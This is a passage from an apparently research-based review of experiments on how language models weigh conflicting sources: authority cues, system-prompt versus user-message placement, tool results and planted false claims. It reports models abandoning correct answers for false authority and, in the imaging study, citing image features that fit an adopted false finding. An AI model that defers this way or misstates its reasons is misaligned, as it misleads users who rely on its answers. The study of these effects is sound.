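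The test gives weaker evidence about how much the preferences matter. Eight of the models gave the third option, "can't be answered", an average probability below 13 percent, with or without named sources. OLMo-2 7B gave it 0.2 percent even when two anonymous tables contradicted each other and it was plainly the best reply. Such a model's failure to abstain is little evidence of its confidence. Some larger models abstained often. Naming the sources raised Qwen2.5-14B's average probability of abstaining from 46 to 56 percent, so it often treated the question as unresolved despite having a preference between the sources.

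### A "verified source" against known facts

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions, which models can often answer correctly. Kumar and Chopra gave each model a question with two possible answers and asked for a reply in a short sentence. They then asked again with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is X", where X was the wrong answer. The flip rate, the share of previously correct answers that changed to X, was between 45 and 88 percent in seven of the eight models.

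Because each question has only two options, some of the "previously correct" answers must have been guesses. If a model picks at random on questions it can't answer, it will get about half of them right. Its error rate without the note is therefore a rough estimate of the share of all questions it got right by luck.

| Model | Wrong without the note | Correct answers that may be luck | Flip rate |
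|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9% | 10% | 88% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53% | possibly all | 83% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23% | 30% | 65% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10% | 11% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25% | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 9% | 45% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3% | 3% | 1% |

OLMo-3.1 performed no better than chance, so its flip rate doesn't show that the note overrode any knowledge. Chance explains much less of the result for Grok, Gemma and GPT-5.4. In one striking case, Qwen3.5 correctly answered that the third colour of the Hungarian flag is green, but answered blue when the note gave blue as the colour. A model with reliable knowledge of this flag should change its answer only if the source is almost infallible.

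Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception, with a flip rate of 0.6 percent. Kumar and Chopra could extract an answer from only 77 percent of its replies, but the proportion was the same with and without the note, so excluding the other replies probably doesn't hide a large effect. Gemini may have kept its answers because it had high confidence in them, or because it detected that the note was a test. Its low flip rate with false notes also doesn't show whether it would use a true one, because it made so few mistakes without the note.

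OLMo-2 is a different kind of exception. The note had a large effect on it, but so did a user who claimed to be an expert. The verified source influenced most of the other models more than that user did. OLMo-2's high flip rate therefore does not show that verified sources have a special influence on it.

Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note for the five open-weight models. The weakest version was "One source suggests the answer might be X", and the strongest cited a verified source. In every model the weakest note caused the fewest flips and the strongest the most, although the two versions in between did not always follow the order of strength. Gemma's rate of wrong answers was about 13 percent with the hedged note, 21 percent with a more assertive one, and 66 and 67 percent with the two versions that mentioned verification. However, the notes differ in the strength of the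 claim as well as in the source. Even a fully trusted source should have less influence when it says the answer "might be X" than when it says the answer "is X".

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) avoided this problem by using the same sentence throughout, "A [person] thinks the answer is [X]", and changing only the person. It tested 11 models on mathematics, law and medicine, and suggestions generally had more influence when the person had a higher rank. On one set of medical exam questions, a small DeepSeek-R1 model was right 54 percent of the time without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion from a first-year medical student lowered this by 2 percentage points, and the same suggestion from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36. A correct suggestion from the physician raised it by 38 points.

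The physician's correct suggestions thus removed, on balance, about 83 percent of the model's errors, while the wrong ones removed about 66 percent of its correct answers. The model accepted true claims somewhat more readily than false ones, so its own knowledge still had some influence. This fits updating better than blind obedience to rank, though an ideal updater might have resisted the false claims more strongly.

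If a title counts as evidence, it should also count for more in its holder's own field. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found this pattern with academic journals. When models chose which paper to recommend from options that differed only in the journal's name, they picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for medical papers and 19 percent for computer vision papers. This suggests that models respond to more than general prestige, although recommending a paper is not the same as accepting what it says.

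### What each design says about belief

With invented facts, the model has no parametric knowledge to favour either answer. Schuster and colleagues confirmed that without sources, the models chose the altered values between 49 and 54 percent of the time. Since the original log-odds are close to zero, the prior weight in the evidence-integration law hardly matters, and the result mainly reflects the evidence term. In the trivia experiment, a flip can come from either term, because the model may overweight the verified source or underweight its own knowledge. Running the same notes on invented facts would help distinguish these two causes.

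Using invented facts makes belief harder to study. The model had no earlier belief about Sarah Kim to give up, and there is no real Sarah Kim to ask about later. A model will choose the registry's date whether it considers registries reliable or merely supposes that the registry is meant to be right in this exercise. The model's ranking of sources is still evidence against the simplest form of conditional answering, in which the speaker makes little difference, because answering "according to the text" doesn't settle which of two conflicting tables to follow.

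Trivia questions are about the real world, so a changed answer replaces one the model would otherwise have given. But "the verified source" also sounds like an answer key, so the model may repeat the note's answer because it thinks the task requires it, without believing it. The effect of stronger wording does not rule this out, because a more authoritative note is also a clearer hint about which answer the tester wants. If Qwen3.5 later chose green when asked to buy cloth for a Hungarian flag, that would be reason to think it never believed the note. Neither experiment included such a follow-up.

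### Stated trust and actual influence

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly about their preferences, with questions such as "Who do you consider more trustworthy?", and compared the replies with the models' behaviour for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models. In 139 of the 195 comparisons, the model favoured the same source type in both, but more strongly in its reply. In 38, its reply favoured the opposite type. For instance, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B sided with younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but named the older ones as more credible when asked. The models also agreed with each other more in their replies than in their behaviour. One possible explanation is that a direct question elicits the conventional opinion about a type of source, which need not determine how the model resolves a particular conflict.

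Khan and colleagues compared 12 models' stated rankings of real news outlets, journals and online shops with the rankings implied by the models' behaviour. The agreement between the two varied widely. They also gave the models real news coverage of 3,855 events and swapped the outlets' names between articles. The swaps changed which articles the models chose, and telling the models not to favour any source made little difference.

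Earlier models also showed the mismatch. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 real web pages that argued opposite sides of a question. The models' ratings of how convincing a passage was were only weakly related to which side they took. Their choices depended heavily on how relevant the passage was to the question and hardly at all on whether it cited scientific references. Wan and colleagues did not show the models where the pages came from, so the study tests the effect of a passage's content, not its source.

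The same gap appears when models judge the content of evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) kept the speaker and the estimate fixed and varied the supporting statistics. In one case, an analyst reported a margin of error far too narrow for the sample size. Six models caught this at least 95 percent of the time when reviewing the claim alone. But across all the scenarios, when the models had to combine four sources, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much to the analyst's influence as valid ones did. A source can therefore gain influence by sounding rigorous, even if the model can recognize that its statistics are impossible.

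Zhang and colleagues found an even wider gap in some current models. They swapped the track records of two disagreeing sources, one usually right and the other no better than chance. Nearly all the stronger models could identify the source with the better record. If nothing else favours either side, the swap should change every choice. It did for GPT-6 Sol, but it changed only a third of Claude Opus 4.7's choices, 6 percent of GPT-5.4's and none of Qwen3.8-27B's.

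A model that ignores the source in one prompt may still use it in another. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 percentage points. Setting them out as a structured record, with an explicit rule for weighing evidence, raised it to 64. So if changing the speaker has no effect, the tester can't conclude that the model considers the two speakers equally reliable.

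## Experiments that move the same text between system prompt and user message

A tester can also keep the speaker and the wording the same and move the claim from the system prompt to the user message. Suppose the freight agent books a lorry in 60 percent of runs when the claim that the ferry is cancelled is in the system prompt, but in only 40 percent when it is in the user message. The agent may give the system prompt more authority, but the claim's position could also explain the difference. A system prompt normally comes first, while a claim added to a user message often goes after the question, which puts it closer to the agent's answer.

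### What else moves with the text

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, point out that an instruction's source determines its position in the input, the role of the message that carries it, and the label that names it. Chat software makes these three hard to separate. Qwen3.5's software, for instance, rejects a system message anywhere but at the start, so a tester can't put one after the user's question. In all three model families that Laddha and colleagues tested, the software also writes any tool descriptions into the system or developer message, so text in that message sits beside them, while text in the user message comes after them.

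Message boundaries also matter. Laddha and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as two ways of naming the fields in a file. When both instructions were in one user message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that obeyed either one. When each had its own user message, that range fell to 23 to 63 percent. Moving a claim from the user message to the system prompt separates it from the user's question if the two shared a message.

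### One paragraph in three places

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated channel from position by placing the same paragraph in three parts of the prompt:

1. at the end of the system message;
2. at the top of the user message, before the question;
3. in the user message, after the answer options.

Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and cut each question to four options. The main results come from 300 "known" questions, which the model had answered correctly in all seven screening tests. It had answered another 100 "boundary" questions correctly in three to five of the tests. The paragraph always recommended the wrong option that the model had been most likely to choose during screening. Kawada and Kellis found that models accept their own most frequent errors far more readily than other errors, so this choice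 makes the model more likely to follow the advice.

In its shortest form, the paragraph was a note such as "Note from the session organiser: The answer is B." Ni varied the speaker and how confident the note sounded. A longer version added a persuasive but false argument for the same option, written by another language model. If e is the error rate, Ni's comparisons give two quantities:

channel effect = e(system message) − e(before the question)

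position effect = e(before the question) − e(after the options).

The table shows error rates on known questions, averaged over two speakers and two levels of confidence. Without advice, the error rate was 0.9 percent.

| Advice | End of system message | Before the question | After the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note only | 11% | 14% | 22% |
| Note with false argument | 62% | 67% | 40% |

The channel effect was −3.4 percentage points for the bare note and −5.6 for the note with an argument, so the advice was slightly *less* persuasive in the system message. The position effect was −7.8 points for the bare note and +27.3 for the argument. (Ni calculated these effects only from questions with a readable answer in both places, so they differ slightly from the differences in the table.)

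The usual comparison is between text in the system message and text after the options. If Ni had made it, the bare note would have seemed about half as persuasive in the system message and the argument about 50 percent more persuasive, mostly because of the difference in position. A tester might have concluded from the note that the model distrusts its system prompt, and from the argument that the model defers to it.

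Ni repeated the experiment with an independently written prompt. The argument again led to many more errors when placed before the question (62 percent) than after the options (37 percent). For the bare note, the error rates in the three places were 13.2, 12.5 and 15.0 percent, so the position effect shrank to about 2.5 points and the channel effect almost vanished. This is possibly because the original system message included an instruction to think for itself shortly before the note, and the new one did not.

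The channel effect also varied between speakers, which the averages don't show. With the original prompt, a confident note from the session organiser produced an error rate of 20 percent in the system message and 29 percent before the question, a channel effect of −9 points. For the same note from another participant, the effect was only −1 point. Naming the organiser instead of a participant raised the error rate by 8 points when the note was in the system message and by 32 points when it came after the options. An experiment that changes only the named source could therefore find a small or a large effect depending on where it puts the claim.

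An ideal Bayesian would give the same answer wherever the paragraph appeared, so the position effect can't be a response to the strength of the evidence. These models process each word using only the words before it, which may explain the effect. An argument can influence how the model interprets the question and the options only if it comes before them, whereas "The answer is B" means little until the model has processed option B. Ni did not test this explanation.

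Moving text between the assistant's and the user's messages also mattered less than what the text contained. On boundary questions that the model had first answered correctly, a note giving a wrong answer and a false argument for it led to errors 40 percent of the time. The error rate fell to 21 percent when the prompt first showed the model's own correct reasoning as its previous reply, and to 16 percent when the user message quoted the same reasoning as another participant's solution. Showing the model its earlier reasoning also made its wrong answers harder to correct. A note with only the correct answer fixed 80 percent of the model's initial mistakes when nothing came before it. That rate fell to 23 percent when the prompt first showed the model's faulty reasoning as its own, and to 45 percent when it quoted that reasoning as someone else's.

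Ni's experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the channel, because moving the paragraph into the system message also puts it in a different message from the question. Ni also tested only one model, which had its extended reasoning mode turned off and explained each answer in a few sentences.

### When a channel changes only what the model says

The channel can also affect whether a model objects to a claim without affecting whether the model accepts it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in a model's own reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They repeated it in an added message, either from the user or in a "memory" block in a system message, followed in both cases by the same request to check the work. They counted how often the model explicitly rejected the statement.

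In arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B rejected a false statement 60 percent of the time when it appeared in the user message and 87 percent when it appeared in the system message. In logic puzzles the order reversed, with 93 percent for the user message and 77 percent for the system message. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same reversal. The exact differences are weak evidence, because each figure rests on only 30 problems and the system version had memory tags that the user version lacked. By default, models adopted a false statement from an outside source at most 3.3 percent of the time, and they often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. A tester who counted only explicit corrections could therefore wrongly conclude that a model believed the statement. When Chen and colleagues told the models to trust the statement without checking it, the models stopped resisting it, which looks more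 like compliance than a change in belief.

### Descriptions of the user

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) made an earlier, influential comparison using information about the user. In *Position is Power*, they tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B. They told each model that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a chronic illness, and asked for a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups. They also asked the models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and loan applications.

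For the descriptions, a separate program scored how negative each text was on a scale from 0 to 1. For every group described, Neumann and colleagues took the gap between its most and least negative descriptions across the 50 kinds of user, then averaged these gaps. In five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the information about the user was in the system prompt rather than the user message, by between 0.062 (Gemini Flash-8B) and 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). In GPT-4o mini, it was 0.003 smaller. Sonnet, for example, described centrists as defenders of an unjust status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user message did. In the ranking task, putting the information in the system prompt moved five of the six models further from the rankings they gave without any information about the user.

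This design does not isolate the effect of the channel, because the wording changed too. Position stayed roughly constant, since the description of the user came before the task in both versions. The user message introduced the identity with only "I am". The system prompt introduced it with "You are talking to" and also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that followed this instruction would write different descriptions for a socialist and a nationalist, and in some replies the model even wrote as though it had the user's illness. The study shows that system prompts of this kind can bias a model's answers, but not that the same sentence would have less influence in a user message.

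### Rules and definitions

For instructions, the effect of the channel differs from model to model. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that followed up to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid. The rules were either in the system prompt or at the start of the user message, with the system prompt left empty, so they came before the task in both cases. With 160 rules, moving them to the user message had these effects on the share of rules followed:

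| Model | Change in rules followed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear change |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 |

Each placement had 80 essays per model. The published margins of error seem to be calculated as if every rule were a separate test, although each essay accounts for 160 of them, so the small change for Qwen 27B may be chance. The larger changes still go in opposite directions, so neither placement has a general advantage.

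Moving definitions between the system prompt and the user message also had mixed effects. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with invented names such as "tomil", so the models had to rely on the definitions in the prompt. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning sorted 91 percent correctly when the definitions were in the system prompt and 68 percent when they were in the user message. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with the definitions in the user message, at 59 percent against 53. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 100 percent either way, so the gap probably reflects how well the model applied the definitions, not how far it trusted them. Lin also varied where the definitions appeared within the system prompt, which mostly made little difference, but did not test different positions within the user message.

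Laddha and colleagues found larger effects when instructions conflicted. They put a policy from the operator, the party running the application, at the start of the input, in either the system message or a user message, and labeled it the same way in both. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy over the conflicting instruction less often when the policy was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The tool descriptions may have caused this drop, since it did not occur in formatting tasks, which had no tools. In those tasks, two models that OpenAI had trained to rank developer messages above user messages followed the policy 11 to 14 points more often when it was in the system message.

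### What a system-prompt insertion can show about belief

A rule such as "send all freight by road today" is neither true nor false, so an agent that follows it shows only compliance, unless its behavior also changes on tasks the rule doesn't cover, such as advising foot passengers. We also can't use a model's obedience to measure how credible it finds a channel. In Qwen3.5-27B, the average channel effect was under 6 points for Ni's false answers but 18 to 26 points for the policies in Laddha and colleagues' tool and file tasks.

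A claim such as "the user is a road haulier" may change the agent's answer without showing whether the agent believes it. The agent may praise lorries to please a haulier without changing its view of the ferry. If the prompt also includes an instruction to answer in keeping with the user's identity, the tester can't tell whether the agent accepted the claim or followed the instruction. A better test is a question whose answer depends on the user's job but not on the user's preferences, such as whether the user is likely to have a lorry licence.

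Comparing the system prompt with the user message is more informative for a factual claim, such as "the ferry is cancelled today", if the wording and position stay the same. Ni's results are evidence against compliance as the explanation for exam questions, because putting the advice in the system message did not make it more persuasive. But the model may still have followed the advice without believing it, as with the "verified source" notes in the trivia experiment.

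Most belief tests also use a different kind of claim from Ni's notes, which came from a named speaker and contradicted something the model could usually work out for itself. In a system prompt, the developer more often states a fact directly, about a situation the model can't check. The freight agent might reject a participant's wrong answer to an exam question and still accept the developer's word that today's ferry is cancelled.

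## Experiments comparing users, documents and tools

An agent usually learns that a ferry is cancelled from a source other than its system prompt, such as the customer, a company file or a tool that checks the port's website. Four studies from 2026 compare sources like these, and their results seem to conflict. Documents had more influence than users in one study, and tools had more influence than users in another. In the third, a tool result had no more influence than plain text, and in the fourth, a doctor's quoted opinion had far more influence than a tool.

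### "I assume" and "documents say"

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used 1,221 commonsense questions with five options and 1,319 school arithmetic problems with four. One question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure, and the right answer is a bank. Each question came in 13 versions:

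- one with no claim about the answer;
- four with a single claim, which came from either the user or a document and was either right or wrong;
- eight with a claim from each, covering every combination of right and wrong in both orders.

Wrong claims repeated the model's own mistake. If the model had made none, they named the wrong option it considered most likely.

Li and colleagues then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each source changed the odds of a correct answer. The user's *odds ratio* is the factor by which a correct claim from the user multiplies those odds, compared with no claim from the user. The document's odds ratio works the same way. Dividing one by the other gives

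reliance ratio = user's odds ratio / document's odds ratio,

so a value below 1 means that the document had more influence. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering commonsense questions, the ratio was 9.67/22.33, or 0.43. This was the lowest of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The highest was 1.55, in Llama-3.1-70B before its training as an assistant. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations and averaged 0.90.

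The same ratio can mean a large or a small difference in answers, depending on how likely the model was to be right beforehand. If the Qwen model started with a 50 percent chance of being right, a correct claim from the user would raise that chance to 91 percent and one from a document to 96 percent. If it started with a 10 percent chance, the claims would raise it to 52 and 71 percent.

The ratio also uses only correct claims, but the models treated wrong ones similarly. On the commonsense questions, they kept a correct answer 41 percent of the time when the user contradicted it and 31 percent of the time when a document did.

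However, both claims were sentences in the user message, placed before the question, so the models never received a document. The user's claim might read "The answer is bank, I assume", and the document's claim "The answer is bank, documents say". The study therefore compares two attributions within the user message, and the second is a user's report of what some unnamed documents say.

The wording may explain part of the documents' advantage. In the short claims about commonsense questions, the user thinks, believes, supposes, reckons or assumes an answer, while documents may "state", "note" or "say" it. In arithmetic, documents can "show" or "demonstrate" the answer, which implies that it is true. The user's and documents' claims therefore differ in strength as well as in source, as with the trivia notes about a "verified source".

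A second set of claims supports this explanation. GPT-4o wrote each claim as a full sentence about the question, with a phrase such as "from what I recall" or "according to recent findings". The average ratio rose from about 0.85 with the short claims to 0.97 on commonsense questions and 0.99 in arithmetic. Li and colleagues suggest that natural, relevant text hides the cues about its source. But the user's phrases had also become firmer, such as "I've seen" and "I've calculated", while documents now often used "suggest" or "indicate", and these changes in wording could also explain the higher ratios.

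The order of the claims mattered more than their source. Li and colleagues divided each model's total reliance among the user, the document and the model's own knowledge. On the commonsense questions, the median shares were 29 percent for the user and 22 percent for the document when the document's claim came first. When the user's claim came first, the shares were 20 percent for the user and 36 percent for the document. The claim nearer the question had more influence in both cases, and the same reversal occurred in arithmetic. The overall preference for documents appears only after averaging the two orders.

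Most models also accepted claims whether they were right or wrong. Li and colleagues called a model "impressionable" if it adopted at least half of the correct claims that contradicted its wrong answers and kept fewer than half of its correct answers when a claim contradicted them. Depending on the source and the question set, 18 to 26 of the 27 models met this description. On average, they adopted 78 to 90 percent of the corrections and kept 31 to 41 percent of their correct answers when contradicted.

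This is a poor record, but it doesn't prove that the models were irrational. Suppose a listener assumes that strangers are right two times in three. With five options, a stranger's claim then multiplies the odds of the named answer by 0.667 × 4/0.333, or 8. The wrong claims always named the model's second most likely option. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.70 and that option 0.15 should switch, because it favors its own answer by less than 5 to 1.

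Li and colleagues also changed the instructions for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Without special instructions, the model kept 45 percent of its correct answers when a claim contradicted them. This fell to 33 percent when the system prompt told it to use only the user's statement, and rose to 57 percent when the prompt told it to use only its own knowledge and ignore statements from users or documents. Instructions therefore affect uptake, but compliance probably doesn't fully explain it. A model that adopted claims only because it treated doing so as part of the task should have stopped when told to ignore them, but this one still lost 43 percent of its correct answers.

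### A calculator's result, returned or reported

Kawada and Kellis varied whether an answer came from the user or from a tool. In the user version of their arithmetic experiments, the user might ask for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and add "For reference, my calculator showed 137." In the tool version, the system prompt described a calculator, an assistant message called it, and a tool message returned 137. The models could reply only with a number.

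All nine models accepted wrong values more often from the tool. In a fit covering several wordings, the odds of acceptance were about 3 times higher for the tool than for the user in Qwen3-4B, and more than 100 times higher in Llama-3.1-70B. The tool's name ("calc", "python" or "math_eval") made little difference.

The channel affected both terms of the evidence-integration law. The prior weight, which would be 1 for an ideal Bayesian, was lower for tool results in every model:

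| Model | Prior weight, user's sentence | Prior weight, tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Suppose the freight agent favours pier 1 over pier 3 by 18 to 1 and then reads that the ferry leaves from pier 3. With Gemma-4-E4B's weights, a user's sentence would shrink those odds to 5.7 to 1 before the evidence term is applied. A tool result would shrink them to 1 to 1, so even slight evidence would then decide which pier the agent favours.

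Changing the user's wording from "my calculator showed" to "I believe the answer is" reduced uptake of wrong values in all nine models, by a median of 18 percentage points. This is evidence against deference as the main explanation, because a model that mainly deferred to the user should respond at least as strongly to the user's own opinion as to a calculator reading. The result fits updating better, since calculators make fewer arithmetic mistakes than people. When the user reported the calculator's answer but was "not fully sure I typed it in right", uptake was between the levels for the other two wordings in eight of the nine models.

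Mentioning a calculator in the user message can thus give a claim more influence. To test whether a tool message adds further influence, Kawada and Kellis scored 300 problems per model with the value in a tool message and again with it in a user message that said "my calculator showed". In every model, the tool message produced a larger evidence term for the shown value, with medians differing by 5 to 12 units of log-odds, and a lower prior weight. Both forms attribute the value to a calculator in almost the same way, so most of this difference must come from which message contains the value.

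Some extra trust in the tool message is reasonable, because a user can mistype a sum or misread the display, whereas the tool receives the exact expression. But the tool version also shows the model asking for the result, and its system prompt includes the words "the result will be provided". A model might take this to mean that it should report whatever the tool returns. To separate the two explanations, a tester could show the model a tool result it had not requested.

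Not every model simply repeated the tool's output. Llama-3.3-70B accepted a wrong product from the tool much less often when the last digit was wrong than when it was correct. A model can detect a wrong last digit without doing the whole calculation, because the last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product. Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, accepted both kinds of error at nearly the same rate.

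The tool's advantage was also less consistent outside arithmetic. It remained in ordinary word problems, but it reversed in two Llama models, including Llama-3.3-70B, in a combined analysis of word problems, systems of equations and logic puzzles. Llama-3.3-70B also adopted wrong answers less often from a tool than from a user when writing the complementary strand of a DNA sequence. But Ministral-14B relied more on the tool when searching a DNA sequence for a stretch that could code for a protein. The user's question in these science tasks ended with "Use the tool", so the instruction to rely on it was clearer than in arithmetic. If compliance explained the tool's influence, the advantage should have been at least as consistent in these tasks as in arithmetic.

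### A stronger comparison changes the result

A claim can also appear in a tool's output without any new evidence for it. Suppose the freight agent guesses on Monday that a customer prefers road transport and saves a note. On Friday, it searches its notes and gets the guess back as a tool result, with a record number and a date. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on an artificial version of this problem.

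In each conversation, the model was asked for the code assigned to an item with a meaningless name. It could answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN. One or more messages stated a code, but the experimenter kept the "correct" code hidden, so the model could not tell whether a message was true or false.

In the first two studies, the user told the model to retrieve a particular record. The next messages showed a tool call, its result and a statement by the assistant, after which the user asked for the code. In one version, the tool result gave a code for the item in question and the assistant's statement concerned some other item. In the other version, the two swapped places. These are the numbers of trials in which the model gave the false code:

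| Study | No claim | Earlier assistant message | Tool result | Announced text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 24 | 0 of 22 | 14 of 24 | – |
| Second | – | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 | – |
| Third | – | – | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The second study repeated the first study's main comparison, and the result met a criterion Bronder had set in advance. A reader could easily have concluded that Opus 5 trusts tool results more than text.

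But the assistant's statement had no more effect than saying nothing. The user had asked for a record, the record was for a different item, and the assistant then stated a code for the right item without giving a source, so a sensible reader would abstain. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the tool result had special authority or the assistant's statement was just unusually poor evidence.

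The third study compared text and tool results on fairer terms. The user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. One was a tool result, and the other followed as ordinary text in the same message and data format. Bronder varied which of the two named the item. Opus 5 adopted the code from the text every time and the code from the tool result in 57 of 60 trials, abstaining in the other three. A claim in plain text was therefore fully effective when the task presented it as a record.

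This doesn't show that the two channels are equally influential, because the text condition reached 100 percent and the tool result could not have scored higher. Bronder also could not reverse their order, because Anthropic's message format requires a tool result to come before any ordinary text in the same message. The third study shows that Opus 5 can accept a record without a tool result, but a harder task might still reveal a preference between the two channels.

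The size of the effect was also unstable. The rate for tool results halved between the first two studies, which ran four days apart under the same model name. Chance could explain this, since two reasonable tests gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.02. Which code was used may also have mattered, since in the first study the model accepted SABLE from the tool in all 8 trials but AMBER in only 2 of 8.

Bronder also tried attaching warnings to the tool result, including a field that marked the record as "unchecked". The model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials without the warnings and 15 of 24 with them. In trials where the record happened to be correct, the number of right answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12 when the warnings were added. The model had no way to distinguish true records from false ones, so the warnings could not have made it reject only the true ones, and it makes more sense to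 combine the two kinds of trial. Across both kinds, the model accepted the record in 25 of 36 trials without warnings and 18 of 36 with them. The warnings may have made it somewhat more cautious, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

In a separate run, Bronder gave Opus 5 a reliable tool for checking a record and invited the model to use it. Opus 5 called the tool in all 144 conversations and then gave the correct code every time, including in the 96 where a planted code could have been false. This run also changed the instructions and the description of abstaining, so the tool may not explain all of the improvement.

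The result still affects how we interpret the other three studies. A model that treated the record as a fixed rule of the exercise would have had little reason to replace its code with the checker's. Opus 5 seems to have used the record as the best available answer and dropped it when the checker gave a better one. Updating would explain this, but so would conditional answering. There was no real item for the model to hold a belief about, and it may only have been trying to give the code that the exercise counted as correct.

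### A radiologist's opinion against an image tool

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, found that text can be much more persuasive than a tool. They gave four Claude models 20 medical images, each with a yes-or-no question. A model first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding that contradicted the correct answer, either from an image-analysis tool or as a quotation from a radiologist, and answered again. The main results cover only the cases in which the first answer was correct:

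| Model | Correct first answers | Changed after the tool | Changed after the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

No model ever changed its answer for the tool but kept it for the radiologist. Two other ways of introducing the radiologist's claim gave similar results, although Opus 5 changed only 7 of its 13 answers with one of them. The exact rates are unreliable because the sample is small. Roy and colleagues, who had planned to use 251 questions, call the study a pilot. But for the two newest models, the gap between the sources is unlikely to be due to chance.

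The comparison changes much more than the speaker. The tool's finding came as structured data in a tool message labelled with the tool's name, while the radiologist's came as a sentence in the user's text. The model also had to request the tool's finding, and it sometimes didn't. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, and the analysis counted the other 7 as resistance to a claim the model had never seen. Counting only the cases where the model saw the claim raises Sonnet 5's rate of changed answers from 20 percent (3 of 15) to 38 percent (3 of 8) and hardly affects Opus 5's.

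Roy and colleagues also ran a version in which the tool returned the correct finding. In 16 of 18 cases, Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong, so it was largely ignoring the tool rather than selectively rejecting false findings. The correct finding could have fixed some of its mistakes.

The models' explanations make the radiologist's influence harder to interpret. On one image, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm kept its normal domed shape, with no flattening to suggest over-expanded lungs. After the radiologist's claim, it reported over-expanded lungs and said the dome was gone. Across the conditions with false findings, models cited the image as the basis for between two-thirds and all of their changed answers, and they almost never mentioned that the finding contradicted what they had thought before. The claim may have changed how Opus 5 interpreted the image,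 which would be a real change of view about the patient. Opus 5 may instead have adopted the radiologist's conclusion and then described an image to match, which could be mere agreement.

### Which differences could reconcile the results

The speakers' likely reliability explains much of the conflict. A calculator is nearly infallible at arithmetic, unlike a user who says "I believe". An unnamed image-analysis program could be excellent or useless, whereas a radiologist has years of training in the same task. A listener could therefore trust a calculator more than a user, and a radiologist more than an image tool, without generally preferring tools or people.

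The results for Opus 5 fit this account. It answered 13 of 18 questions (72 percent) correctly from the image. If its confidence matched its accuracy, the Bayesian rule for two options implies that it should have followed any radiologist with higher accuracy and ignored the tool if it expected the tool to do worse. Haiku 4.5's behavior is harder to justify. It answered 18 of 20 cases correctly without help, but abandoned 15 of those 18 answers when a tool of unstated accuracy contradicted them.

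The experiments also differ in what the model already knew. Opus 5 followed the tool result in 57 of 60 of Bronder's trials but in only 1 of 13 medical cases. In Bronder's trials, it had no reason to favour one code over another, so even weak evidence could decide the answer. In the medical cases, it had its own reading of the image and had already committed to an answer. This explains why the same model can follow one tool and ignore another. It does not explain why the radiologist changed the model's answers when the tool mostly did not, since both contradicted the same first answers.

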